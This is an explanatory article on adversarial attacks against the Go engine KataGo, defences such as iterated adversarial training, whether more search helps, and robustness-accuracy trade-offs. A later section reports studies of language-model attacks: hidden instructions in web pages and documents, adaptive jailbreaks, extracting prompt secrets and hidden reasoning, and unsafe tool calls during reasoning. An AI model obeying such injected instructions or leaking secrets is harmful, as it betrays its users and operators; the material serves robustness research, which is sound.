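Most versions of Go forbid moves that recreate an earlier board position, because otherwise the players could capture and recapture for ever. The rule in these games, positional superko, compares only the stones on the board and ignores whose turn it is. In a simplified example, a KataGo stone sits in the middle of three points in a row, with an empty point on each side:

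1. KataGo plays on the left point. This makes a pair of stones whose only liberty is the right point.
2. The adversary plays on the right point and captures both stones.
3. KataGo wants to capture the adversary's new stone by playing in the middle again.

The third move would leave one KataGo stone in the middle with an empty point on each side, exactly as before the first move, so the rule forbids it. KataGo could get around the rule by first making a threat elsewhere that the adversary had to answer, because that exchange would change the board.

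The adversary sets up the gift so that one of its dead groups comes back to life if KataGo can't recapture. The website's page *Positional adversarial training* describes a typical game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. From move 206, KataGo offered two stones several times, at first harmlessly. At move 344 it offered two stones where the adversary could revive a dead group, and by move 347 that group had two eyes. The same thing happened on the left side at move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

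KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves the repetition rule forbids. But Wu found that changing this rule made no difference to the network's predictions in these positions. The rule almost never affects the best move in ordinary games, where the same shape often occurs harmlessly. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralised from those cases. Older KataGo networks also misjudge the positions, so training on rings probably didn't create this weakness.

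The gift adversary's training program stopped games after 900 moves and scored the board as it stood, and the adversary learned to prolong many games to that limit. The researchers worried that it would learn to stop in positions it would lose if play continued, so they began counting games that reached the limit as losses. This reduced the share of such games from 59% to 22%. They then made the penalty larger than for any normal defeat, which reduced the share to zero.

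### Larger rings

Tseng and colleagues also retrained the cyclic adversary against KataGo networks from late 2023. The new version won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits, and it nearly always built the same shape inside the ring. They suspect it varied so little because KataGo's training had left fewer positions to exploit.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary won 3% of its games at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits.

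The researchers then trained the 2023 adversary further, against the May 2024 network, for 293 V100 GPU-days. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits. The win rate was still rising when they stopped because training was becoming expensive.

| KataGo network | New attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring at the side | 4,096 | 47% |
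| May 2023 | Ring at the side | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The table doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat between December and May. The larger-ring adversary won 35% of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against that network did. That adversary had probably got stuck on a plan that was hard to improve, so its win rate understated the network's weakness.

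Pelrine learned to carry out all three of the newer attacks by hand. The gift attack worked only against KataGo without search, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The ring with the fixed inner shape worked at 512 visits after more than 20 failed attempts. Pelrine won by making the decisive threat look like an ordinary attempt to capture valuable stones nearby. The larger ring was easier and beat the December network at 4,096 visits after two failures.

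### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers mainly want a strong engine, so they devote little of its training to rings. Tseng and colleagues tested a more intensive defence, iterated adversarial training, in which the engine trains against the latest adversary, then the adversary trains against the improved engine, and the cycle repeats. They started with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary and ran nine rounds.

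In each defence phase, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. In the games against the adversary, the network learned only from its own moves, so about 90% of its new training data came from self-play. In preliminary tests, a self-play share of 80% or less often made the engine weaker, and a share of 95% or more slowed its progress against the adversary. Each defence phase ended when KataGo's win rate stopped improving.

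KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. With at least 16 visits, it also typically beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the adversaries were weak players overall.

After the ninth defence, the researchers trained the adversary once more, and it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine new adversaries captured rings, but the groups inside the rings differed. One adversary built a very large inner group, and the last built a small diamond of four stones. People would defend against all of these in much the same way, by capturing the inner group in time, but KataGo had to learn many of the variations separately.

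The last adversary was developed from the ones KataGo had trained against. To test the defence against an adversary developed separately, the researchers took an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and trained it only against the final engine. It still learned a cyclic attack, with less than 5% of the computation used to train the engine. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

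The researchers call this the atari attack, after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. The adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari while KataGo builds a long ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones separated by two empty points. It is normally very secure, because if the opponent plays on one of the points, their owner can connect on the other. But each connection can use up one of the ring's liberties. *Iterated adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo connected at moves 218 and 220, then made a mistake at move 222 that let the adversary capture the entire ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones in atari.

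Another new adversary began its games by passing several times and then built a fairly conventional ring. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Changing one setting that controls when KataGo may pass defeats this adversary, but the researchers expect training with the new setting would have produced a different attack.

### What attack and defence cost

Training the nine defences took 282 V100 GPU-days, while training the nine adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. KataGo never trained against the ninth adversary, which was used only for testing. Excluding that adversary, the ratio is still about 15 to one.

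| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

A Go engine can learn to stop a known attack with little compute, but this doesn't mean that the defender has the advantage. To prepare for unknown attacks, the defender must spend compute both on finding them and on training against them, while an outside attacker needs to find only one that works.

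Some comparisons also understate how much compute attacks need relative to defences. The atari attack's figure of less than 5% comes from dividing its 1,401 GPU-days by the 28,296 spent on the defended engine. But 21,681 of those days went into ordinary KataGo training before the experiment began. (Wang and colleagues' estimate for the same network was lower.) The defence itself took about 6,600 GPU-days, including the training of the adversaries it was trained against. The atari attack used about 21% as much compute as that, which still favours the attacker.

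The experiment may also understate what iterated training could achieve. In rounds five through eight, the adversaries trained only against engines with 64 visits or fewer, because the researchers were running short of compute. Three of these adversaries did particularly poorly once KataGo had 16 visits or more, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much an engine learns from defending against such weak attacks. Nor can we tell from the amounts of compute in the table whether KataGo became harder to attack over time, since the researchers stopped the rounds for different reasons and probably wasted 420 GPU-days in the fourth round on a poor training schedule.

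Defending against a fixed attacker isn't always this easy outside Go. Peng and colleagues retrained the victims on one of their StarCraft II maps against three hostile bystanders with a fixed policy. The training never converged, and it noticeably harmed the victims' performance when nobody was attacking.

### Why the next ring still works

Wu's comment on the transformer engine applies here too. There are a vast number of kinds of cyclic fight, and an attacker needs only one that works. In an interview published by Go Magic in March 2026, Wu explained that even ordinary capturing races differ in many ways. The groups may have different numbers of liberties, share some of them, or have eyes of different sizes, and three or four groups may be involved at once. If a race had only eight such features with three possibilities each, there would be 6,561 combinations, and a ring adds more.

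A person doesn't need to see every combination, because the idea of a ring carries over from one to the next. KataGo's learning also carries over to some extent, since the first few thousand positions made a difference to others. But the nine rounds suggest it doesn't do so reliably, since a different inner group was enough to beat the engine again.

Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest making the engine learn more from each example, though they don't know of an existing training method for Go that would do this. They also suggest finding varied attacks with much less computation, so that the engine can train on far more of them. For this they propose methods such as latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal activations instead of searching for a complete attack.

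MADRID, the method that searched for football positions where TiZero played badly, could also supply examples. Samvelyan points out that it is fast and doesn't depend on a particular type of agent. MADRID sets up positions directly, but that would matter less here because KataGo already trains from positions set up by hand. However, the method needs a reference player that handles the position better than the victim, and another engine with the same blind spot would not qualify. The cyclic adversaries might serve as reference players for rings, but they would help little in finding weaknesses of an unknown kind.

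### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers have continued to correct known blind spots. The project's *Extra Networks* page, which lists specially trained networks, warns that one privately tuned network from 2024 may lack some of these corrections, which continued through 2025. It also warns that a very small network may be unusually weak with very large groups and capturing races, "more than neural nets in Go already are".

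Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on rings in general. He expects some large ring with the right combination of features will still fool it.

KataGo's release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) include an experimental feature from October 2025 that deals with blind spots during analysis. If a user explores a line far enough for KataGo to discover a good move it had overlooked, the engine can reuse that discovery when the user returns to an earlier position. The feature was off by default at release. It should help people who review games, but it doesn't help KataGo in a real game, where no one can guide it to the overlooked move before it has to play.

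Wu's interview is good evidence that the old attacks now work less often. But every earlier network that beat the old attacks lost many games once researchers trained new attacks against it. Neither the interview nor the announcements about KataGo's new transformer networks give a win rate against an adversary newly trained to beat a 2025 or 2026 network.

### Populations and equilibria

Other training methods might find rings without help from a person. Population methods keep many different players and train new ones against a mixture of them, so an agent does not play only against its current self. Tseng and colleagues consider this promising and cite three examples: policy-space response oracles (PSRO) from 2017, the league of agents that trained DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar, and a 2022 study by Czempin and Gleave on reducing exploitability. They did not test any of these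 in Go.

Population training guards against the rock-paper-scissors cycling that can occur in self-play. The nine-round defence already had part of this benefit, since KataGo kept its games against earlier adversaries and continued to beat them, but the defence lacked a large and varied set of attackers. The first eight attacks took an average of about 514 GPU-days each. At that rate, 100 attackers would take around 51,000 GPU-days, more than twice Tseng and colleagues' estimate for training the 2022 KataGo network. A population would also need a way to keep its attackers different, because 100 that all exploit similar rings would add little.

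Equilibrium-seeking methods are designed to find a policy that no opponent can exploit. Counterfactual regret minimization does this by repeatedly shifting towards choices that would have done better in the past, and programs that used it have beaten professional poker players. DeepNash, the 2022 method for Stratego, handles a game tree 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. Tseng and colleagues think PSRO or DeepNash might automatically discover strategies like the cyclic attack and train the engine to resist them.

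DeepNash shows that equilibrium-seeking methods can work in enormous games, but not that they would discover ring-shaped groups in Go. A policy can be close to an equilibrium in the positions it usually meets and still play badly in rare ones. The only convincing test would be to train a strong Go engine with one of these methods and then train a new adversary against it.

That test would also need a large enough board. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a different training method for two-player games and includes 9-by-9 matches against two older Go programs, GnuGo and Pachi. Such matches measure ordinary strength. Even an attack by the original cyclic adversary would reveal little about rings at that size, because the adversary needs a board of at least 12 by 12.

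### Engines that keep learning

In all these experiments, the attacker could practise against a victim that didn't change in response. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while an adversary is still trying to learn an exploit. They also mention stateful defences, which record past queries and can look for signs of an attack across them. For example, a server that hosts a Go engine might detect that one player keeps building the same strange group, and retrain the engine before the player perfects the attack.

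KataGo's public training run already works like a slow version of this defence. The gift attack and the ring with a fixed inner shape both nearly stopped working within about three months of its developers learning about them. But the larger ring needed only 293 GPU-days of further training, which 100 V100 processors could complete in about three days if the work divided evenly. Attackers could also exploit frequent updates, because an engine that learns from its opponents' games might learn something harmful from games played for that purpose.

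Updating would probably help a closed engine more than an open-source one. Anyone can download a KataGo network and practise against it where its developers can't watch. To attack a closed engine, someone would have to practise in games that the owner can watch, or learn an attack on an open engine and hope that it also works on the closed one.

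## Does more search at decision time protect an agent?

More search makes a Go engine harder to beat, but no practical amount protects it from the strongest attacks. The original cyclic attack still won 72% of its games when KataGo used ten million visits a move. Language models that reason for longer also resist some attacks better, but not all.

A Go engine can try out a move, search through the likely replies and find that the move loses. An ordinary image classifier has no equivalent of this search, because it computes one answer and stops. Randomized smoothing runs a classifier many times, but each run only classifies another noisy copy of the same image.

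### How search corrects a mistake, or fails to

Suppose KataGo's policy head gives 90% probability to a move elsewhere and 5% to the move that would save its ring. Early passes through the search tree mostly follow the favoured move. If some of them reach the capture of the ring, the very low evaluations there pull down the favoured move's average. The search then sends more passes to the saving move until it has the most visits, and KataGo plays it.

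More search protects an agent only if the search tries the opponent's best reply. KataGo uses its own policy head to estimate which replies are plausible. Under its search formula, an untried reply to which the policy head assigns probability P gets a bonus of about 1.1 × P × √N after N visits to the position. Suppose the reply that dooms the ring needs a bonus of 0.1 to overtake one that looks better. The search first tries it after about 8,300 visits if its probability is 0.1%, or about 830,000 if its probability is 0.01%.

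Even then, the network may misjudge the resulting position. The ring is still on the board and the value head still rates it as safe, so the search moves on to other lines. The evaluation may not change until the search gets close to the capture, and the number of lines grows quickly with depth. With three plausible moves a turn, there are 729 lines six moves ahead and 6,561 eight moves ahead.

The cyclic adversary seems to have learned to set deeper traps. Wang and colleagues examined 25 games that an earlier version of the adversary won against KataGo at 1,600 visits. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 games that the final version won against KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

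The adversary's win rate could fall with more search even if KataGo judged rings no better, because KataGo might build fewer of them or play moves the adversary doesn't expect. Wang and colleagues therefore took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, returned to the last position in each where KataGo could still have won, and let it search for longer.

| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
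|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

So more search does improve KataGo's judgement. But these positions came from games against the earlier adversary, which had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it a billion visits on each, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

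### Win rates at different depths

The table compares how often each attack won when the victim searched less and when it searched more. The last column gives the average fall in the adversary's odds each time the victim's visits double. Odds are wins divided by losses, so a 75% win rate means odds of 3 to 1. The column uses odds because a win rate near 100% has little room to change.

| Victim | Attack | Less search | More search | Fall in odds per doubling |
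|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Pass | 99.9% at 1 visit | 15.3% at 8 | 94% |
| Original KataGo | Cyclic | 97.3% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million | 21% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring at the side | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 33% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 19% |
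| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 16% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Atari | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 79% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Opening passes, then a ring | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 83% |

Three of the eight attacks become largely ineffective after search is doubled a few times. Each doubling cuts the other five attacks' odds of success by between a sixth and a third. Tseng and colleagues report that the gift attack also does poorly against deep search.

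The researchers could not fully explain why some attacks survive deep search and others do not. Those that survive may have had more training, or started from adversaries that could already beat a deep-searching engine. But the larger-ring adversary and the one that opens with passes both started from such adversaries and trained against engines using at most 1,024 visits, and only the larger-ring adversary still works against deep search. Training progress can also change abruptly, as it did when the original cyclic adversary learned to beat deep search, so a stalled attack might still improve.

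Search appears to help more after adversarial training, but the evidence is mixed. The December 2023 network cut its attacker's win rate by 38 percentage points with 16 times as much search. The original KataGo needed over 2,400 times as much for a cut of 25 points. But each doubling of search by defended engines reduced the larger ring's and the ninth adversary's odds of winning by no more than a doubling by the undefended engine reduced the original attack's odds.

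The benefit of search is clearer against attacks the engine has trained on. The May 2023 network beat the original cyclic adversary in most games without search, and won all 50 games with 32 visits. During the last round of iterated training, KataGo's win rate against the latest adversary was about 97% throughout at 300 visits, while at 8 visits it rose from 49% to 74%. Training probably improves the network's evaluations a few moves before the capture, so the search doesn't have to look as far ahead.

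### What deep search costs

At ten million visits per move, KataGo takes over an hour to choose each move on high-end consumer hardware, so it would need more than six days for its half of a 300-move game. At the same speed, a billion visits would take more than four days for a single move. By comparison, ELF OpenGo used about 100,000 visits per move when it beat top professionals.

Even the gain from one million to ten million visits is uncertain. The adversary's win rate fell from 82% to 72%, but each figure comes from 50 games, so the difference is only five games. The engine with ten million visits also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits.

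More search by the victim also increases the computation needed to train an attack. When Tseng and colleagues trained the atari adversary, reaching a similar win rate against four times as many visits took slightly more than four times the computation. But an attacker doesn't always have to train against as much search as the victim will use. The ninth adversary never trained against more than 512 visits but still worked against 65,536. The defender has to run the deep search on every move, even in games where nobody attacks.

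### Predicting the victim's search

Most of these win rates come from an adversary that predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo didn't search, which makes search look more protective than it is. When the adversary instead ran KataGo's full search to predict each reply, the pass attack's win rate at 8 visits rose from 15.3% to 87.8%. At 16 visits, though, even this stronger adversary won only 8% of games.

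Full predictions are far too expensive against an engine that searches deeply, but partial ones may be enough. Wang and colleagues looked at the nine games out of 50 that the cyclic adversary had lost to KataGo at one million visits. In five of them, it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. They replayed those positions and had the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search:

- With 10 simulated visits, it found the right move in two positions.
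- With 100, it found the right move in three.
- With 10,000, it found the right move in four.
- With 100,000, it found the right move in all five.

Simulating 100 visits would add about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, or 6% of what KataGo was using. If the adversary had gone on to win those three games, its win rate would have been 88% instead of 82%.

Giving the adversary more search didn't help. The cyclic adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits, even against a victim with 4,096. An adversary therefore doesn't need to match the victim's search, and extra computation is better used to predict the victim's moves more accurately.

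### Does longer reasoning protect language models?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and letting it write more of them resembles giving a Go engine more visits. But KataGo's search applies the rules of Go exactly, so a line that goes far enough reaches the actual capture. A language model usually has to judge its own steps, and an attack that misled it once may mislead it again.

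In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker filled the passage with examples of a wrong answer, such as seven times the correct one. For an attack of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. It sometimes rose at first, probably because a model that reasoned very little could not follow the attacker's pattern.

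Longer reasoning also helped against instructions hidden in a web page, and in most settings the attack's success rate fell to zero. It helped in nearly all tasks even when the attacker had access to the model's weights, though a strong enough attack of this kind still often worked.

The results for harmful requests were mixed. Against a fixed set of 35 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules, more reasoning steadily improved the model's responses. But an attacking program that could revise its request up to 25 times usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because the program often removed the harmful intent from its request, so answering might not break any rule. This explanation is plausible because the same kind of program succeeded less often on arithmetic as the model reasoned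 longer, and a wrong arithmetic answer is unambiguous.

Forty human testers also found the model harder to break when it reasoned more. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between hardly differed.

An attacker can also try to make the model reason less, which an opponent in Go can't do to KataGo. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. The model's operator could detect such an attack by watching for unusually short reasoning.

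### Replications and counterexamples

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 open models. They cut off the reasoning at a set length, and if a model stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted with the least and the most reasoning tested.

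| Attack | Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a document | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Attempts to extract a secret from the prompt | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |
| Hidden instructions, judged by the reasoning alone | R1-Qwen-14B | about 90% | below 20% |
| Instructions to make unsafe tool calls while reasoning | Phi-4-reason | 100% | about 87% |

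The results in the first three rows largely match the findings of Zaremba and colleagues. Wu, Xiang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to their prompts, which contained rules to ignore instructions in the document or to protect the secret. With more room to reason, the models could recognise and apply those rules. But the attacks came from fixed datasets, so the results don't show how well the models would resist an attacker who adapted to them.

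The last two rows show how longer reasoning can backfire. If each token (a word-like unit of text) has a 0.01% chance of revealing a secret, 100 tokens have a 1% chance and 16,000 have an 80% chance. This matters if an attacker can read the reasoning. It matters less for hidden instructions, because the model may mention an instruction while reasoning and still ignore it in its answer. Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

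A later paper, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), tested models that read both images and text and had received different amounts of adversarial training. Extra reasoning helped already robust models most, and model size did not explain the difference. The paper proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. That fits the Go results for familiar rings, where a trained network needed only a little search. The paper notes that the benefit of reasoning fades when attackers can use gradients or images, but argues that extra computation can still help in those cases.

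These language models all date from 2024 or 2025, so their exact scores may not apply to current ones. The problem with tool calls is more likely to last, though Wu, Xiang and colleagues only simulated the tools. KataGo can examine a terrible move in its search without playing it, but a language model that calls tools while it reasons may send an email or delete a file before it detects the mistake.

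## Must robustness cost ordinary performance?

Robustness necessarily lowers ordinary performance when an attacker can hide information that a good decision depends on. In most other cases the loss seems to come from limited data and imperfect training, and newer methods have reduced it. A perfect Go player would be robust without playing any worse, but KataGo became somewhat weaker when researchers trained it intensively against attacks.

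### Accurate but fragile features

More accurate image classifiers have often been easier to attack. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and fitted a curve to the results. On that curve, the perturbation needed to fool a network with 80% accuracy is about a third as large as the one needed for a network with 60% accuracy. The paper suggests this may be because a network that reacts to small differences between dog breeds labels more dogs correctly, but also lets an attacker change the predicted breed with a smaller perturbation.

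Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which the trade-off is unavoidable. Each input is labelled +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

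Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier can therefore be very accurate without the strong feature.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, can move the weak features' mean from 0.03 to −0.03, so that they look exactly as if they came from the other class. Their average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The same shift is far too small to flip the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1.

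Tsipras and colleagues prove that against this attacker, any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δp / (1 − p)

Take p = 0.95 and a classifier that is right 99% of the time, so that δ is 0.01. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs. The classifier is wrong on only 1% of inputs, so even if all its errors fall within that 5%, it follows the strong feature on at most one in five of them. Under attack, the weak features always point to the wrong class, while the strong feature is still right on 95% of inputs. Those inputs look just like the ordinary 5%, so the classifier again follows the strong feature on at most one in five. It therefore gets at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of the attacked inputs right.

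A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy could reach at most 76% under attack. One that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without an attack, which is the best possible robust accuracy here. More data would not help, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with the exact probabilities of every input.

Experiments on real images partly fit this account. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on few images, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. With the full datasets, it reduced ordinary accuracy, and larger training perturbations reduced it more.

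### Choosing a balance with TRADES

Standard adversarial training trains only on attacked images, so it gives the developer no direct control over how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a method called TRADES that does. It starts by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

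robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. TRADES gives each part its own term in the training loss:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term compares the network's output on the original image x with the correct label y. The second measures the largest difference between the output on x and the output on any permitted image x′. It doesn't use the label, much like the smoothness penalties that researchers later used for agents. The developer balances the two terms by setting 1/λ, the weight on the second.

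Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20 gradient steps:

| Weight (1/λ) | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers ordinary accuracy by about four points and raises accuracy under attack by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers ordinary accuracy by another five points and raises accuracy under attack by only six. On handwritten digits, going from 0.1 to 5 lowers ordinary accuracy by a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier. How much ordinary accuracy a network loses by becoming more robust therefore depends on the task and on how robust the network already is.

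### Are the classes really too close together?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that robust image classifiers need not lose ordinary accuracy. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes is 0.212 apart. The usual attacker can change each value by at most 0.031, and so could turn two images into the same picture only if they were within 0.062 of each other. The classes were also far enough apart in the three other datasets tested, after the researchers set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images.

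They then proved that such a gap is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose that any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest possible image. If an attacker changes a cat image by less than r, the result is still within r of the original and more than r from every possible dog image, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

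But this classifier depends on having every possible picture of a cat or a dog, including those nobody has taken. The proof shows that a suitable classifier exists, but it doesn't show that a network could learn it from 50,000 photographs. The distance measure also makes it easy for pictures to count as far apart, because even two photographs of the same cat will often differ a lot in at least one of 3,072 values. And a gap between the collected photographs doesn't determine how the pictures in between should be labelled. In the small labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, changes of up to 8/255 turned some CIFAR-10 images into convincing pictures of something else.

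The two papers' proofs don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the classes overlap and the attacker can shift each weak feature by the full distance between the class averages. Yang and colleagues reply that real image classes don't overlap like this, and that the usual attacks change images by much less than the distance between classes. Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply, writing that even if a perfect classifier exists, today's networks may get their accuracy from fragile features, which robust training takes away.

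Yang and colleagues attribute most of the loss in ordinary accuracy to poor generalisation, meaning that the networks do much better on their training images than on new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of ordinary training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. Under attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.5%. An ordinary network's accuracy was only six points lower on test images than on training images.

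If poor generalisation is the cause, standard remedies for it should improve both kinds of accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With one TRADES setting on photographs of house numbers, dropout raised accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4% and ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and even the best robust network with dropout was more than seven percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary network.

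Other researchers blame a shortage of data. Yang and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues' example of a task where learning to be robust takes more data than learning to be accurate. An ordinary network can supply more data by labeling extra images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines this with TRADES, so the robust network learns to match the ordinary network's answers on the extra images and to keep its own answers steady under attack.

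Later results support the data explanation. The 2025 vision transformer by Wu, Song and colleagues, which trained largely on synthetic images, is about one percentage point more accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images than the ordinary network on the RobustBench leaderboard. An ordinary network of the same size, trained with the same extra images, would probably be even more accurate. But a developer with enough data and computing power can now train a robust network at least as accurate as a typical ordinary one.

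### Perfect play and weak opponents

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go has no fundamental trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance, because it is a zero-sum game. White's 6.5-point bonus rules out draws, so with perfect play one colour can always force a win. A perfect player with that colour beats every opponent, whether a professional, another engine or an adversary that builds rings, so its ordinary and worst-case win rates are both 100%.

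The argument applies less well to the player with the other colour, who loses to a perfect opponent whatever they do. In theory, then, all of that player's moves are equally bad. Against real opponents, some of those moves would win far more games than others, but a strategy that only protects against the worst case need not choose them.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the conflict more clearly. Choosing all three equally often breaks even on average against any opponent, including the player described earlier who chooses rock 40% of the time. Always playing paper gains an average of 0.1 a round against that player but loses 1 a round to an opponent who always plays scissors. A compromise is to play paper in half the rounds and mix equally in the rest, which gains 0.05 a round against the rock player but could lose 0.5 a round to the worst opponent. So even in a zero-sum game, a player may have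 to take a risk to profit from an opponent's mistakes.

Handicap games in Go raise the same problem. An opponent with nine extra stones would always win with perfect play, so an engine that expected perfect replies would evaluate every move as a loss. To win, it has to try moves that a better opponent could punish. The cyclic adversary takes an extreme form of this gamble, giving up nearly all ordinary strength to exploit one mistake that KataGo makes.

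However, none of this explains why KataGo loses its ring-shaped groups. Judging these groups correctly would never force it to play worse in other positions. If robustness to cyclic attacks weakens KataGo's ordinary play, the cause must be how the network learns.

### What adversarial training did to KataGo's strength

A real engine has a limited number of weights and a limited training budget, so learning about rings can weaken its play in ordinary positions. After nine rounds of iterated adversarial training, Tseng and colleagues' engine had an estimated rating 107 points below that of the network it started from. The original won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits a move. All nine defended versions were slightly weaker than the original. Even so, the final engine's estimated rating of 5,017 is more than 1,100 points above the highest that any human had reached by May 2024.

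Some of the 107-point loss may not have come from playing the adversaries, because the researchers also changed other parts of the training. To keep the experiment simple, they used a single ruleset and switched off handicap games, variation in White's bonus and several other features of KataGo's usual self-play. They also had to cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a tenth of its usual value because the engine otherwise became much weaker at first.

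KataGo's developers used far fewer ring positions, and their networks show no measurable loss of strength. Tseng and colleagues estimate a rating of 3,951 for the December 2023 network and 3,967 for the May 2024 one, both at 64 visits. These networks are also stronger than the best older KataGo designs at the same computation per move. That doesn't prove the ring positions did no harm, since the networks might have improved more without them. The networks were also much less thoroughly defended, and new cyclic attacks still beat them.

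Training on rare positions can also help in ordinary games. KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from unusual positions, including many from the Flying Dagger opening. The transformer engine trained without these positions and lost to a professional who played that opening.

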